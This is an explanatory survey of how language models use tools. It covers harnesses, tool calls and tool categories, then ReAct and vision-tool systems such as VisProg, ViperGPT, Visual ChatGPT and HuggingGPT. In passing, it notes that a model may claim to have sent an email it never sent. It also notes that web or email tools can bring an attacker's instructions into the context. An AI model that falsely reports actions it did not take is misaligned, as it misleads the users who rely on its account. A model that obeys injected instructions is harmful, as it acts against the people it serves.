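# Tool use by language models: function calls, code execution, outside services, and the part computer vision played

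## How text from a model becomes an action

In tool use, a language model writes a request, other software carries it out, and the model is given the result to read. A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A token is the unit of text the model reads and writes, often a word or part of one. The program running the model picks a token, adds it to the end of the text, and repeats the process until the reply is complete. The model's context is all the text it can read when it produces the next token, including the user's question, any standing instructions from the company running the service, and whatever the model has written so far.

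A language model on its own only produces text. Training fixes the network's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, so the model has no access to this morning's news. Lambert's 2026 lecture, *Basics of LLM Tool Use and The Road to Today’s Agents*, gives two examples of this limit. If a user asks who is president today, the model can answer only from its training data, which may be out of date, though one web search would correct the answer. The model can't even attempt the second request, which is to move all the research papers in a downloads folder to another folder and rename them by date. Similarly, a model can write an excellent email but can't send it, because no part of the network connects to a mail server.

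Arithmetic is a subtler case because a model can always produce a number. It predicts the digits that seem likely to come next, and these may differ from the calculated result. Models have become much better at arithmetic in the past few years, partly by writing out intermediate steps, but their answers are still not guaranteed to be correct. *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models*, a survey by Hu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), lists imprecise computation among the main limits of a model working alone, along with fixed knowledge and an inability to interact reliably with external systems.

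### One cycle of call and result

A tool is a program outside the model that can run at the model's request, such as a search engine, calculator, calendar or payment system. The harness is ordinary software that checks the model's output for these requests, runs the requested tools and returns the results to the model.

Andrew Ng, the computer scientist who founded the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, gives a simple example in *Agentic Design Patterns Part 3, Tool Use*, a letter in the company's newsletter (The Batch, April 3, 2024). A user wants to know what $100 becomes after 12 years at 7% compound interest.

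Before the model sees the question, the harness places descriptions of the available tools in the context. Each one gives a tool's name, purpose and arguments, usually in a machine-readable format called a schema. For Ng's case, the harness might describe a tool named python-interpreter that accepts a line of Python code and returns its value. The model processes these descriptions like any other text in its context. According to OpenAI's developer guide, *Function calling*, the descriptions go into the system message, the block of standing instructions at the start of the context, and customers pay for them as input tokens. A long list of tools therefore makes every request more expensive and takes up space in the context. OpenAI suggests making fewer than 20 tools available at the start of a turn, partly because models choose more accurately from a short list.

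The model then writes its reply. It could guess at a figure, but training or examples in the prompt have made another continuation more likely, and it writes this:

`{tool: python-interpreter, code: "100 * (1+0.07)**12"}`

A tool call is text in an agreed form that names a tool and supplies its arguments. For example, a model might call a Python tool with the code `100 * 1.07 ** 12`, which multiplies 100 by 1.07 to the twelfth power (the double asterisk means "to the power of"). The model writes this text by predicting one token at a time, just as it would write a poem, and the code has not yet been run.

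Next, the harness scans the output for text in this format, extracts the tool's name and the code, and passes the code to a Python interpreter. Ng describes this as a post-processing step and notes that the exact format varies between systems. His letter doesn't give the result, but the interpreter would return 225.2192, to four decimal places. The harness adds that number to the context as a tool result and runs the model again. The context now contains the tool descriptions, the question, the model's call and the result, so the model will probably continue with a sentence telling the user that the investment will have grown to $225.22.

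The model has now stopped writing calls, so the harness shows the sentence to the user and the cycle ends. If the question had needed another call, the model could have written one, and the harness would have repeated the cycle. Anthropic's guide to its Claude models, *How tool use works*, describes the procedure as a loop that continues as long as the model's reply ends in a request for a tool. Lambert writes the loop in about a dozen lines of Python. Most developers now use "agent" to mean a model and a harness that repeat this cycle until a task is done.

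Even when the cycle works, each call adds at least one more round trip to the model. Anthropic advises against using tools for jobs such as translation or summarising, which a model can do from its training alone.

### The model requests, the harness executes

A model does not itself search the web or run code, though it is harmless shorthand to say that a chatbot did. As Lambert writes, "The model's only power is emitting tokens." The string in Ng's example is only text on a screen unless a harness looks for it. A model can also state confidently that it has sent an email when it never produced a call, in which case no email was sent.

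According to Anthropic's guide, Claude never receives the code behind a customer's tool, only the schema and whatever the tool returns. If the tool returns a wrong temperature, the model will probably repeat it unless another source contradicts it.

The harness can run in the customer's application or on the provider's servers, and the model's part is the same either way. Most commonly, the customer's application executes the calls. For some tools, such as web search, Anthropic runs the loop and executes the calls on its own servers, and the developer receives a reply after several searches have taken place.

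This division matters for safety because it lets the application check a call before running it. Aalto University's *Tools, Agents, and Workflow Automation*, part of a programming course, lists what the application decides once a call arrives: whether the call is valid, how to format the result, and whether the model gets another turn. It describes the separation as one of the main safeguards in such systems. That seems right, but the separation protects nobody if the application runs every valid call immediately, because the model then decides, in practice, which actions are taken.

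An agent's behaviour therefore depends on both the model and the harness. Lambert observes that the same model acts very differently in different harnesses, and treats agent test scores as measures of the model and harness together.

### Tools that read, tools that compute, tools that change something

A model outputs a call that fetches the weather and a call that refunds a customer in much the same form, as a name with some arguments. The calls differ in what happens after the harness runs them.

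*What Are Tools Anyway?* (2024), a survey of tools from the language model's perspective, sorts them into perception, computation and action. Perception tools, such as a calendar lookup, collect information from the environment. Computation tools, such as the interpreter in Ng's example, work something out without needing to observe or change anything outside. Action tools change the state of the world outside the model, for example by sending an email, deleting a file or placing an order. One tool can do several of these jobs. The survey illustrates this with SQL, the standard language for querying databases, in which one command can take a square root, another can list the names in a table, and a third can insert a new row. A harness that grants "database access" as a single permission therefore allows all three kinds of use.

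A model that reads the wrong data or writes the wrong formula wastes a cycle and can try again, but a mistaken action may have effects that nobody can undo. Even a correct action can do damage if it happens twice. Suppose the harness submits a payment and the connection drops before the confirmation comes back, so the context shows an error. Retrying is sensible after a failed search, but here it may pay the bill a second time. Programmers call an operation idempotent if repeating it with the same arguments has no further effect, and many of the most useful actions are not idempotent.

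For this reason some designers divide the third kind again. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) separates "write" tools, whose changes someone can later correct, from "destructive" ones, whose changes are permanent. It therefore instructs models to confirm before doing anything irreversible, never repeat an action that creates, sends or pays, and read the current data before modifying it. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026), a design for business software, has a "commit" category that covers irreversible actions and also those that reach beyond the caller's own area, such as publishing content to every store in a chain. Every commit call requires a preview and may also require a person's approval.

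Such labels help only if they are true and somebody acts on them. The Model Context Protocol, an open standard through which applications discover and call tools on separate servers, lets developers label a tool as read-only, destructive or safe to repeat. A tool without labels is treated as potentially destructive and unsafe to repeat. The standard's maintainers stress that the labels are only hints, since a dishonest server can declare a tool read-only and delete the user's files anyway (Model Context Protocol, 2026). For real guarantees, they advise developers to use controls that do not depend on the labels, such as limits on network access. They also report that businesses want more labels, while developers of autonomous agents find confirmation prompts a nuisance and rely on sandboxes, isolated environments that limit what running code can access.

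The first two kinds of tool can also do harm. A tool that reads web pages or email can bring an attacker's instructions into the context, and a code interpreter can do more than compute unless its environment restricts it. The maintainers think a tool's risk depends on which other tools share the session. A tool that searches email is far more worrying when another tool in the session can send data out.

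### A whole program first, or one call at a time

When a task needs several tools, the model can write out the whole sequence of calls before any of them runs, either as a program or as a plan with placeholders for the results. Alternatively, it can write one call, read the result, and then decide on the next.

Suppose a user asks what the weather will be at her next meeting. The model could write a program that gets the next event from the calendar and passes its location to the weather tool. The model writes the program once, and the harness runs it. But if the location field holds a link to a video call, the program passes a web address to the weather service and fails. A model that waits for each result before making the next call gets the link before it calls the weather tool, and can reply that the meeting is online. A program can include branches for such cases, but only for those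 the model predicted when writing it.

Alternation allows this flexibility, but the model has to reread the earlier context after every call. If the starting context is *P* tokens long and each call with its result adds *d* tokens, a task with *n* calls needs *n* + 1 runs of the model, which together read (*n* + 1)*P* + *dn*(*n* + 1)/2 tokens. With a starting context of 2,000 tokens, 500 more per cycle and ten calls, the total is 49,500, unless the service can reuse its work on the part that repeats. A model that plans everything first may need only two runs, one to write the plan and one to phrase the answer.

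Hu and colleagues trace both arrangements through the research of 2022 and 2023. Their examples of planning include ReWOO, in which the model writes a list of subtasks with named variables and a separate worker fills them in, and LLMCompiler, which works out which calls depend on one another and runs the rest in parallel. AdaPlanner, also in the survey, combines the two arrangements by starting with a plan and revising it as results arrive. The survey also describes work in which the model reasons by writing Python and leaves the calculation to the interpreter. Some of that work used code to direct image-recognition software, and Ng's letter credits computer vision researchers with much of the early work on tools.

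*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), short for "reasoning and acting", is the best-known early description of a model alternating between the two. The researchers, at Princeton and Google, used PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, and left its weights unchanged. They put a few worked examples in the prompt, from which the model picked up a three-part pattern: a thought states in plain language what to do next, an action is a command to the outside system, and an observation is the text that comes back. To answer questions using Wikipedia, the model could search for a page and receive its first five sentences, look up a phrase within the page, or finish with an answer.

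Yao and colleagues describe ReAct as enlarging an agent's set of actions. An ordinary agent chooses from a set *A* of actions it can take in its environment. A ReAct agent chooses from *A* ∪ *L*, where *L* is the set of all possible pieces of language. Choosing from *L* adds text to the context, which changes what the model is likely to write next, but it doesn't affect the environment or bring back any information.

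ReAct's clearest result came from ALFWorld, a text game in which a player does chores in a simulated house, such as finding a piece of paper and examining it under a lamp. With its best prompt, ReAct completed 71% of 134 unseen games. The best prompt with actions but no thoughts completed 45%, and BUTLER, an earlier system trained on about 100,000 expert demonstrations for each type of chore, completed 37%. The choice of prompt mattered a good deal, since ReAct averaged 57% over six prompts. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one Wikipedia page, ReAct scored slightly lower than a model that reasoned step by step without tools, 27.4% against 29.4%. Unhelpful searches disrupted its reasoning, and it sometimes repeated the same thought and action over and over.

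The thoughts may not explain ReAct's success. In *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024) retested ReAct on ALFWorld with four later models and altered the worked examples. One version put all the thoughts at the start instead of between actions. Success rose from 23.3% to 43.3% for GPT-4 and also rose for two versions of GPT-3.5, but fell from 56.6% to 50% for Claude Opus. Replacing the thoughts with a stock phrase that held no information about the task made little difference to the GPT-3.5 models and helped GPT-4, but cut Claude Opus's success rate to 30%. Using examples from a different type of chore hurt performance badly. Verma and colleagues conclude that the models were mostly imitating examples that closely resembled the task. Their experiments count against the claim that thoughts must come between actions,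 at least for models of that period. They did not test the other half of ReAct, because in every version the model still took an action, read the result, and chose again.

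## Programs that let a text-only model work on images

GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI introduced in 2020, reads and writes only text, but it can write a program that passes a photograph to a vision model, a neural network trained for an image task such as detecting objects or writing captions. Two computer vision groups built systems that work this way, VisProg in November 2022 and ViperGPT in March 2023. Their scores are out of date because later language models take images as direct input. Their programs are still worth reading closely because they show how a language model can direct tools without seeing what the tools work on.

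### Networks assembled for one question

Both systems grew out of research on visual question answering, in which software gives a short answer to a plain-language question about a picture. In 2015 most systems put every question through the same neural network. Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Compositional Question Answering with Neural Module Networks*, built a different network for each question out of small reusable networks called modules.

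Most of the modules exchange heatmaps, grids of numbers that are high over the relevant part of the picture. `attend[circle]` should produce a heatmap that is high over circles, and `re-attend[above]` should shift the high region upward. `combine[and]` keeps the overlap between two heatmaps, and `measure[is]` checks whether anything is left. To answer "Is there a red shape above a circle?", the system locates red shapes and circles separately, shifts the circles' heatmap upward, overlaps it with the heatmap for red shapes, and answers yes if the overlap isn't empty. `classify[color]` names the colour of whatever a heatmap highlights.

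The grammar of the question determined how the modules were arranged. An existing language parser reduced "what color is the truck" to `color(truck)`, and fixed rules turned that expression into a network. The modules were then trained together using only pictures, questions and correct answers. The name `attend[dog]` was just a label and gave the module no information about what a dog looks like. But the same module appeared in every question about dogs, so the weight changes that improved the answers tended to make it find dogs.

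Module networks worked well on SHAPES, a set of yes-or-no questions about simple coloured shapes, designed to take several steps to answer. They answered 90.6% correctly, compared with 65.3% for a conventional network and 63.0% for always giving the more common answer. They did less well on a large set of questions about photographs, where the modules alone scored 42.7%, below the 48.8% of a network given only the question. Adding a network that processed the question raised the score to 55.1%, one point above the best earlier result. Andreas and colleagues note that many of these questions are simple and that some answers are easy to guess from the wording alone, such as the colour of a bear, which is usually brown.

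The parser also made errors. It handled most questions about simple properties but reduced "are these people most likely experiencing a work day?" to `be(people, likely)`, which leaves out the work day. The obvious remedy was to learn the arrangement as well. *Visual question answering* (2025), a survey of the field, describes later systems that did this with reinforcement learning.

Learning how to arrange the modules was hard. Neural networks normally learn by calculating how a tiny change in each weight would alter the error, but that calculation can't pass through the choice of the next module, which is all or nothing. Reinforcement learning gets around this by trying out arrangements, scoring the answers they lead to, and making the better arrangements more likely. That would be manageable if the modules already worked, but they were still learning too. *Inferring and Executing Programs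 for Visual Reasoning* (Johnson, Hariharan and colleagues, 2017) explains that the network that writes programs has to find the right one before it has any information about what the functions do, while the modules that carry out those functions have to learn from programs that may not match the question.

On CLEVR, a set of long questions about computer-generated scenes, systems scored higher when they learned from correct programs. The system in *Learning to Reason* (Hu, Andreas and colleagues, 2017) reached 69.0% when it learned its arrangements from scratch, and 83.7% when it first imitated arrangements derived from correct programs and then experimented. Johnson and colleagues trained their program writer directly on correct programs, and got 88.6% with 9,000 of them, 95.4% with 18,000 and 96.9% with all 700,000. People scored 92.6% on a sample of the same questions. CLEVR comes with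 a correct program for every question because software generated the questions from programs. Nobody had such programs for questions that people ask about photographs, and writing them by hand is expensive.

A correct program did not guarantee that its modules worked as intended. Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020), in *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, gave a module network correct programs for sentences about pairs of photographs, then compared each module's output with boxes that people had drawn around the right objects. One version judged 71.2% of the sentences correctly, almost as many as a conventional network, but its modules scored only 0.11 out of a possible 0.89 for finding the right objects. The counting module in this version could find the objects by itself, so the `find` module did not have to learn to do so during training. Simpler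 counting, extra training for individual modules and a restriction on which words each module received raised the score to 0.47, while accuracy fell to 68.7%.

### VisProg

Gupta and Kembhavi (2022) avoided these training problems in *Visual Programming* by training nothing. In VisProg, the system they built at the Allen Institute for AI, GPT-3 writes the program, and the modules are models that other groups had already trained.

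GPT-3 learns the format from worked examples in the prompt, as in ReAct. Each example pairs an instruction with a program that the researchers wrote by hand, usually without looking at an image. The prompt ends with the new instruction and the word "Program:", and GPT-3 continues the text. The modules have descriptive names, such as `Select`, `Replace` and `CropLeft`, that give GPT-3 a good idea of what each one does.

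One of the hand-written examples is a five-line program that answers the question "Does the traffic cone have white color?"

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs such a program one line at a time. It keeps a table of variables that at first holds only the user's picture, under the name `IMAGE`.

The first line, `BOX0=Loc(image=IMAGE, object='traffic cone')`, passes the picture and the words "traffic cone" to `Loc`, a detection model that finds objects from a description. The interpreter stores the coordinates of the resulting box as `BOX0`. The second line, `IMAGE0=Crop(image=IMAGE, bbox=BOX0)`, cuts out that part of the picture and stores it as `IMAGE0`, using only a cropping routine and no neural network.

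The third line sends the cropped picture to ViLT, a small model for visual question answering, with a simpler question than the user's: "What color is the traffic cone?" Suppose ViLT returns "orange", which the interpreter stores as `ANSWER0`. The fourth line puts that word into the Python expression `'yes' if {ANSWER0} == 'white' else 'no'`, which produces "no". The last line marks "no" as the final result.

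GPT-3 writes the program but takes no part in running it. The table therefore carries information from one step to the next, and it can hold things that GPT-3 cannot read, such as a cropped photograph or a set of coordinates. In an editing program, the entries are whole pictures. To replace a BMW with an Audi and a cloudy sky with a clear one, GPT-3 wrote a program that makes the first change, stores the new picture, and makes the second change to that picture.

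VisProg has 20 modules. Some call neural networks for detecting faces, outlining objects or generating images, and others do arithmetic, count boxes or blur a background. One module, `List`, calls GPT-3 itself as a source of facts. If a user asks VisProg to tag the seven main characters of *The Big Bang Theory* in a picture, the program detects the faces, gets the characters' names from GPT-3, and uses an image-matching model called CLIP to decide which name belongs to which face.

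Each module also produces an HTML snippet showing its inputs and output. The interpreter joins these snippets into a record of the whole run, which Gupta and Kembhavi call a visual rationale. A user who gets a wrong answer can look through the record to find the step that caused the error.

VisProg brought modest gains in accuracy on GQA, a collection of questions that need several steps. To limit spending on GPT-3, the researchers tested it on a subset with at most 20 questions of each type. ViLT alone, given each question whole, answered 47.8% correctly. VisProg, which splits up the questions, scored only 48.2% with one random choice of examples in the prompt. It reached 50.5% when it ran five times with different examples and took the majority answer, and 50.0% in a single run with hand-picked examples.

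On the NLVR test, VisProg judged whether statements about pairs of photographs were true, a task that ViLT's question-answering version was not trained for. For "One dog is laying down", the hand-written example program counts the dogs lying down in each picture and checks that the total is one. VisProg judged 62.4% of the statements correctly, compared with 50% for random guessing and 76.3% for a version of ViLT trained further on the task.

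VisProg's visual record also helped the researchers repair failed instructions. In image editing, VisProg carried out 59.8% of 107 instructions correctly, as judged by the researchers. After they looked at the records of the failures and reworded the instructions, it reached 66.4%. A similar exercise with the tagging task raised its score from 63.7 to 75.7. For example, changing "CEO of IBM" to "most recent CEO of IBM" gave `List` a better query. The higher scores include repairs made after seeing the failures, so a user with a new picture should expect results closer to the original scores.

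Gupta and Kembhavi also examined the records of about 100 samples from each task to find the causes of errors. On GQA, the most common cause was a wrong program, which affected 16% of the samples. On NLVR, they attributed most of the errors to ViLT and estimated that a better question-answering model could improve performance by up to 24%.

### ViperGPT

Four months later, *ViperGPT* (Surís, Menon and Vondrick, 2023), from Columbia University, replaced the special program format with ordinary Python. Codex, a relative of GPT-3 trained on large amounts of computer code, wrote the programs.

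Their prompt resembles the documentation for a software library. For each function it gives a signature, which states the function's name, its arguments and the type of value it returns. For example, `find(object_name: str) -> List[ImagePatch]` takes text and returns a list of image patches, which are cropped parts of the picture. Below the signature is a docstring, a short explanation in plain English, often followed by an example of the function in use. The prompt leaves out the code that makes `find` work, which saves space in the context and lets the researchers give `find` a better detection model without changing the prompt.

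The best-known example pairs a picture of two children and some muffins with the question "How many muffins can each kid have for it to be fair?" To answer it, Codex wrote a Python function with a four-line body.

The first line prepares the picture. The second, `muffin_patches = image_patch.find("muffin")`, calls a detection model, which finds eight muffins. The third does the same for "kid" and finds two children. The last line, `return str(len(muffin_patches) // len(kid_patches))`, divides the number of muffins by the number of children. The double slash drops any remainder, so 8 // 2 gives 4 muffins each. The vision model only had to recognise muffins and children. Codex interpreted "fair" as an equal split without seeing the picture, and Python did the division exactly.

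Ordinary Python also gave the programs loops and conditions, which VisProg's format lacked. When asked to find the drink with no alcohol, Codex wrote a loop over the drinks in the picture. The loop gets each drink's name from a vision model, uses GPT-3 to check whether a drink with that name contains alcohol, and returns the first one that GPT-3 classes as alcohol-free. Writing code has since become a general way for models to call tools, most of which are unrelated to images.

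Surís and colleagues mostly compared ViperGPT with other zero-shot systems, meaning systems that had not been trained for the test in question. On RefCOCO, where the task is to find the object that matches a description, ViperGPT scored 72.0%, compared with 58.6% for the next-best zero-shot system and 94.0% for the best system trained on the task. On GQA, ViperGPT scored 48.1%, compared with 44.7% for BLIP-2, a question-answering model that ViperGPT also used as a module. The best trained system in their comparison scored 72.1%.

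VisProg scored 50.5% on GQA and ViperGPT scored 48.1%, but the results are not directly comparable. Gupta and Kembhavi tested VisProg on their own subset, spread across the question types, while Surís and colleagues tested ViperGPT on the test-dev set itself. The systems also used different vision models.

*Analyzing Modular Approaches for Visual Question Decomposition* (Khandelwal, Pavlick and Sun, 2023) casts doubt on part of ViperGPT's advantage. Surís and colleagues had given Codex a different selection of functions for each test, whereas Khandelwal and colleagues gave it the full set every time. Across GQA and OK-VQA, a set of questions that need outside knowledge, ViperGPT went from leading BLIP-2 by an average of 8.7 percentage points to trailing it by 0.8. On GQA alone, it still led by 2.1 points. Surís and colleagues had not released their prompts for the individual tests, so Khandelwal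 and colleagues could not repeat the original experiment exactly, and they didn't test RefCOCO, where the lead had been largest. Still, their result suggests that much of the improvement in question answering came from people choosing functions to suit each test.

Much of ViperGPT's performance came from BLIP-2. With BLIP-2 as its only module, it kept an average of 95% of its score on questions that ask for a direct answer. Without BLIP-2 it kept 84%, because its programs could often use the remaining modules instead. This is decent evidence that the modules were replaceable, but it also suggests that the full set was less necessary.

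### Programs written before anyone looked at the picture

Both systems made mistakes easier to trace than a single large network does. Surís and colleagues claim that their programs are faithful by construction, unlike the module networks, in which `find` often didn't find anything. This is true in a limited sense, because the answer is computed from the recorded values, but those values can be wrong. If the detection model counts a bread roll as a ninth muffin, the program will still report four muffins each, which is the correct answer despite the miscount.

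Because the programs could be inspected, the Columbia group could also measure how much each part mattered. They replaced one function at a time with a version that gave no information, such as a `find` that always returned the whole picture, and recorded how far the score dropped. On RefCOCO, the vision modules and the Python operations were about equally important.

Some failures came from the program itself. Khandelwal and colleagues found that ViperGPT's programs crashed in only 1–2% of cases on the kinds of question its designers had in mind. They crashed in 12% of cases on the multiple-choice version of A-OKVQA, which needs more common sense and outside knowledge, and in 18% on ScienceQA, a set of school science questions. These rates don't include programs that ran smoothly but answered a slightly different question, an error that is harder to catch than a crash.

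A sound program can also fail because of what a module returns. In the traffic cone example, suppose the cone has orange and white stripes and ViLT replies "orange and white". The fourth line checks only whether the reply is identical to "white", so it answers "no", although a person reading the reply would see that the answer should be yes.

GPT-3 and Codex had finished writing by then, so a program could handle a problem only if it already included code for it. ViperGPT's prompt encouraged this with examples containing fallback branches. One example looks for a backpack to the right of a man and, if `find` detects no man, passes the whole question to BLIP-2 instead. The muffin program as published has no such branch and would divide by zero if the detection model missed both children, though the researchers say they removed error handling from their printed examples. Planning every call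 in advance is riskier when the planner can't see the picture, because almost everything about the picture is then a guess.

Khandelwal and colleagues tested an alternative called successive prompting, in which a language model asks BLIP-2 one question about the picture in plain English, reads the answer, and then decides what to ask next. They compared it with a version of ViperGPT that also had BLIP-2 as its only vision model. Successive prompting did somewhat worse on questions that ask for a direct answer, averaging 92% of ViperGPT's score across three of the tests. It did better on multiple-choice questions, scoring 63.0% against 58.9% on A-OKVQA and 64.6% against 47.7% on ScienceQA.

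Khandelwal and colleagues attribute their method's gain to using plain language instead of code. But their method also gave the language model each result before it continued, and the experiment doesn't separate the two changes. The gain could also have come from the language model giving the final answer itself and being able to use its existing knowledge of science. Visual ChatGPT and MM-REACT, two chat systems that appeared in the same month as ViperGPT, also returned each tool's result to the language model before it chose the next step.

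## Chat systems that handled images by file name

Visual ChatGPT and MM-REACT, both from March 2023, connected OpenAI's chat models to vision models and followed ReAct's pattern of alternating calls and results. HuggingGPT, from the same month, plans all its calls first, as VisProg does, but then gives the results to the language model to write the final reply. The chat models in these systems accepted only text, so the harness gave them file names or similar labels and matched each label to its image when a tool needed it. Multimodal models accept images directly, which removes the original reason for using labels, but agents still refer to much of their data by name.

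### Visual ChatGPT

In *Visual ChatGPT*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2023) set out to build a chatbot that could discuss, draw and edit pictures without training a new model. Training one would have taken a lot of data and computing power, and they expected to need as much again to add video or sound. Instead they left OpenAI's text-davinci-003 unchanged and connected it to 22 vision models.

Sixteen of the 22 tools come in pairs. One tool in each pair extracts a simplified version of a picture, such as its edges, a person's pose, or a depth map, which records how far each point is from the camera. The other generates a new picture from that version and a written description. The remaining six caption a picture, answer questions about it, create one from text, remove an object, replace an object, and change a picture's style.

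The prompt describes each tool in plain English, including its name, when to use it, its inputs and outputs, and sometimes an example. The entry for the depth-based generator, for instance, lists its input as a comma-separated string containing the path of the depth map and the user's description. Today a schema holds roughly the same information in a machine-readable format.

Wu and colleagues removed parts of these tool descriptions to see what would go wrong. Without a tool's name, the model guessed names until it found a real one or caused an error. When the usage note was missing or vague, it mistook a request to change the style for one to replace an object. It supplied the wrong arguments without the input format, but still worked without the example. The experiment illustrates how a description can affect the model's behavior, but it doesn't measure the size of the effect, because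 they showed only one conversation for each change and gave no success rates.

When a user uploads a photograph, the harness saves it under a random, unique file name and keeps the picture itself out of the model's context. It then inserts a made-up exchange into the chat history, in which the user gives the file name and the model confirms that it has received the picture.

The harness also adds a few sentences to the end of the user's message. They tell the model to use tools to observe images rather than rely on imagination, and they end with "Thought: Do I need to use a tool?" The question is written as if the model had already begun to reason, so the model will most likely continue by answering it. The harness finds tool calls by matching the model's text against a fixed pattern, which the question makes the model more likely to follow. Without the question, the model could end its reasoning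 too early, and the harness would then show the user everything the model had written as the final answer.

Wu and colleagues illustrate the whole cycle with a photograph of a yellow flower. The user asks for a red flower based on the photograph's depth map, and then for a cartoon version of the result. The language model calls the depth tool with the photograph's file name. The harness runs the tool, saves the depth map as a new file, and adds that file's name to the context. The model's second call gives the image generator this name and a description of a red flower, and the generator draws one with roughly the layout of the photograph. The third call passes the new picture's file name to the tool that changes styles. After the harness returns the cartoon's file name, the model writes its reply and the user sees the picture.

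A request like this leaves several versions of one picture in the conversation, and the model could not tell them apart if their names were purely random. The harness therefore builds each new name from a fresh identifier, the operation, the identifier of the input, and the name of the original. For example, `image/ui3c_edge-of_o0ec_nji9dcgf.png` is the picture ui3c, an edge map of o0ec, which goes back to the original nji9dcgf. The model can infer from the name what kind of picture it has and how it was made, but not what it looks like. If the generator had drawn a pink flower, the names would not have revealed the mistake. The model could have called the question-answering tool to check the colour, but the procedure didn't require it to. Wu and colleagues conclude that the system needs a step that compares results with the user's intentions, and warn that this step would make replies much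 slower.

### MM-REACT

Visual ChatGPT mainly creates and edits pictures. *MM-REACT* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2023) used a similar arrangement to answer questions about pictures. Its chat model, gpt-3.5-turbo, could call Microsoft's commercial services for captioning pictures, reading printed text, and recognising celebrities or receipts. It could also use Bing search and a mathematics tool.

The model again receives the file path instead of the picture. Instructions and examples in the prompt lead it to request a tool when a question depends on what the picture shows. A request contains the watchword "Assistant," followed by a question in plain English and the file path. The harness searches the model's text for the watchword with a regular expression, a notation for describing text patterns, and determines from the request which tool to run on which file.

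A caption is already text, but a detection model also returns positions. The harness writes these out as each object's name and the coordinates of the top-left and bottom-right corners of its box, and adds a sentence explaining the coordinates. In one picture, the box around a frisbee ran from (63, 119) to (133, 177), and the box around a man ran from (66, 386) to (453, 604). The second number in each pair is the distance from the top of the picture, so the frisbee is above the man, as the language model correctly answered.

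How much information this conversion preserves depends on the picture and the question. For a bar chart of fuel costs, the first set of tools returned the caption "a graph of a number of cars", some tags such as "purple", and the position of the bars, but no prices. The model then called a tool to read the text in the image, which returned the prices and car names in a single list, and it matched them correctly. The tools did not return the heights of the bars, but the model didn't need them because the prices were printed on the chart.

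The system did worse on a comic strip that contrasts "before" with "now". In the strip, a person who feels ill and needs to buy a test was once asked "Are you pregnant?" and is now asked about the coronavirus. The text-reading tool returned the words partly out of order and without their positions, so its output didn't show which question belonged to which panel. The model described the strip as one conversation in which someone asks about both, and its explanation of the humour missed the contrast. A stronger language model might have guessed the joke from the words "before" and "now", but it would have had to infer the layout, which a person can see by looking at the strip.

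Some of the mistakes had nothing to do with vision. In the chart conversation, the user later asked how much cheaper it was on average to charge three electric cars than to fuel three petrol cars. The model had all six prices right and wrote out the correct sums, but gave the averages as $18.66 and $101.07. The correct figures are $22.22 and $94.69, so the model overstated the saving by about $10. The published conversation includes no call to the mathematics tool. Yang and colleagues present the exchange as a demonstration of MM-REACT's abilities and don't comment on the error.

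Yang and colleagues acknowledge that turning images into words may be a poor choice for some tasks, and that MM-REACT fails if a vision tool makes a mistake or the right tool is missing. The number of tools was also limited, because their descriptions and examples had to fit in the model's 4,096-token context along with the conversation. Yang and colleagues report no accuracy figures because, they say, suitable labelled tests were lacking. They still claim that prompting is as effective as the expensive training behind PaLM-E, a Google model that takes images directly. Their evidence is a small set of side-by-side examples, which is too little to support the claim. In one example, when asked what a robot will do next, PaLM-E answers "fall", while MM-REACT replies that it can't predict the future.

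### HuggingGPT

Both Microsoft systems relied on a fixed list of tools that the researchers had described by hand. Shen, Song and colleagues (2023) built HuggingGPT to use the much larger supply of models on Hugging Face, a website where developers publish models with descriptions of what they do. It covers 24 types of task involving text, images, sound and video, and handles a request in four stages.

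In the planning stage, the language model turns the request into a list of tasks in JSON, a common text format for structured data. Each task has a type, a number, its arguments, and the numbers of any tasks that must finish first. Suppose a user supplies a photograph and asks for a new picture of a girl reading a book in the same pose. Task 0 detects the pose in the photograph. Task 1 generates the picture, and its arguments contain the label `<resource>-0` in place of an image file. The label stands for whatever task 0 produces.

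The second stage chooses a model for each task. The descriptions of all the models on Hugging Face would not fit in the context, so the software first keeps only models for the right type of task, ranks them by number of downloads, and puts the top few descriptions in the prompt. The language model then outputs its choice and a reason. Wu and colleagues had suggested that a system with thousands of tools might need such a filter. Downloads are a rough guide to quality, and a specialised model that suits the request perfectly may be left off the shortlist.

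The third stage runs the chosen models, in parallel where the tasks don't depend on one another, and replaces labels such as `<resource>-0` with the actual results. Finally, the language model receives the plan, the chosen models and their outputs, and writes a reply to the user.

Shen and colleagues compare their system, which makes a complete plan, with systems that decide step by step and can get stuck in an endless loop after one wrong prediction. They don't say which approach is better or test them against each other.

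HuggingGPT, unlike its two contemporaries, has a quantitative evaluation, in which three people judged how it handled 130 requests. With GPT-3.5 as the language model, 91% of the plans could run and 78% made sense for the request, but the final result satisfied only 63% of the requests. With two smaller open models, Vicuna-13b and Alpaca-13b, that last figure was 16% and 7%. These figures may overstate how well the system would work in practice, because the researchers wrote each request around three to five tasks from the supported list, while real users also ask for things that no tool on the list can do.

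A larger test checked only whether the plan contained the right types of task, not their arguments. On 1,450 requests that needed a single task, GPT-3.5 chose the type in the answer key 53% of the time. GPT-4 had written the key, so this score measures agreement with GPT-4. Experts also wrote plans for 46 complex requests. GPT-4 matched the experts on only 41% of those that needed a sequence of tasks and 58% of those with a more complicated structure, while GPT-3.5 matched them on 18% and 21%. The choice of language model made a large difference to the plans, but adding more than four worked examples to the prompt improved them little.

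In their survey *LLMs Meet Multimodal Generation and Editing*, He, Liu and colleagues (2024) judge HuggingGPT more harshly, writing that it does well on some easy cases but "almost invariably fails" on hard ones. When they asked it for one image, it split the job into two tasks and returned two images. One of the survey's lead writers also built a competing system, ControlLLM, so their judgment warrants some caution, but the low scores on complex requests support it.

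### Passing data by reference

A program passes data by reference when it hands over a name for the data instead of the data itself. VisProg's interpreter did this with its table of variables. In the chat systems, the language model also reads and writes the names as it works, so it can decide what to do with an image based on the results of earlier steps. A file name takes up the same small space in the context however large the file is, and the tool receives the exact contents. Agents now use this method for text as well. For example, an agent can give a program the path of a large spreadsheet without reading every row.

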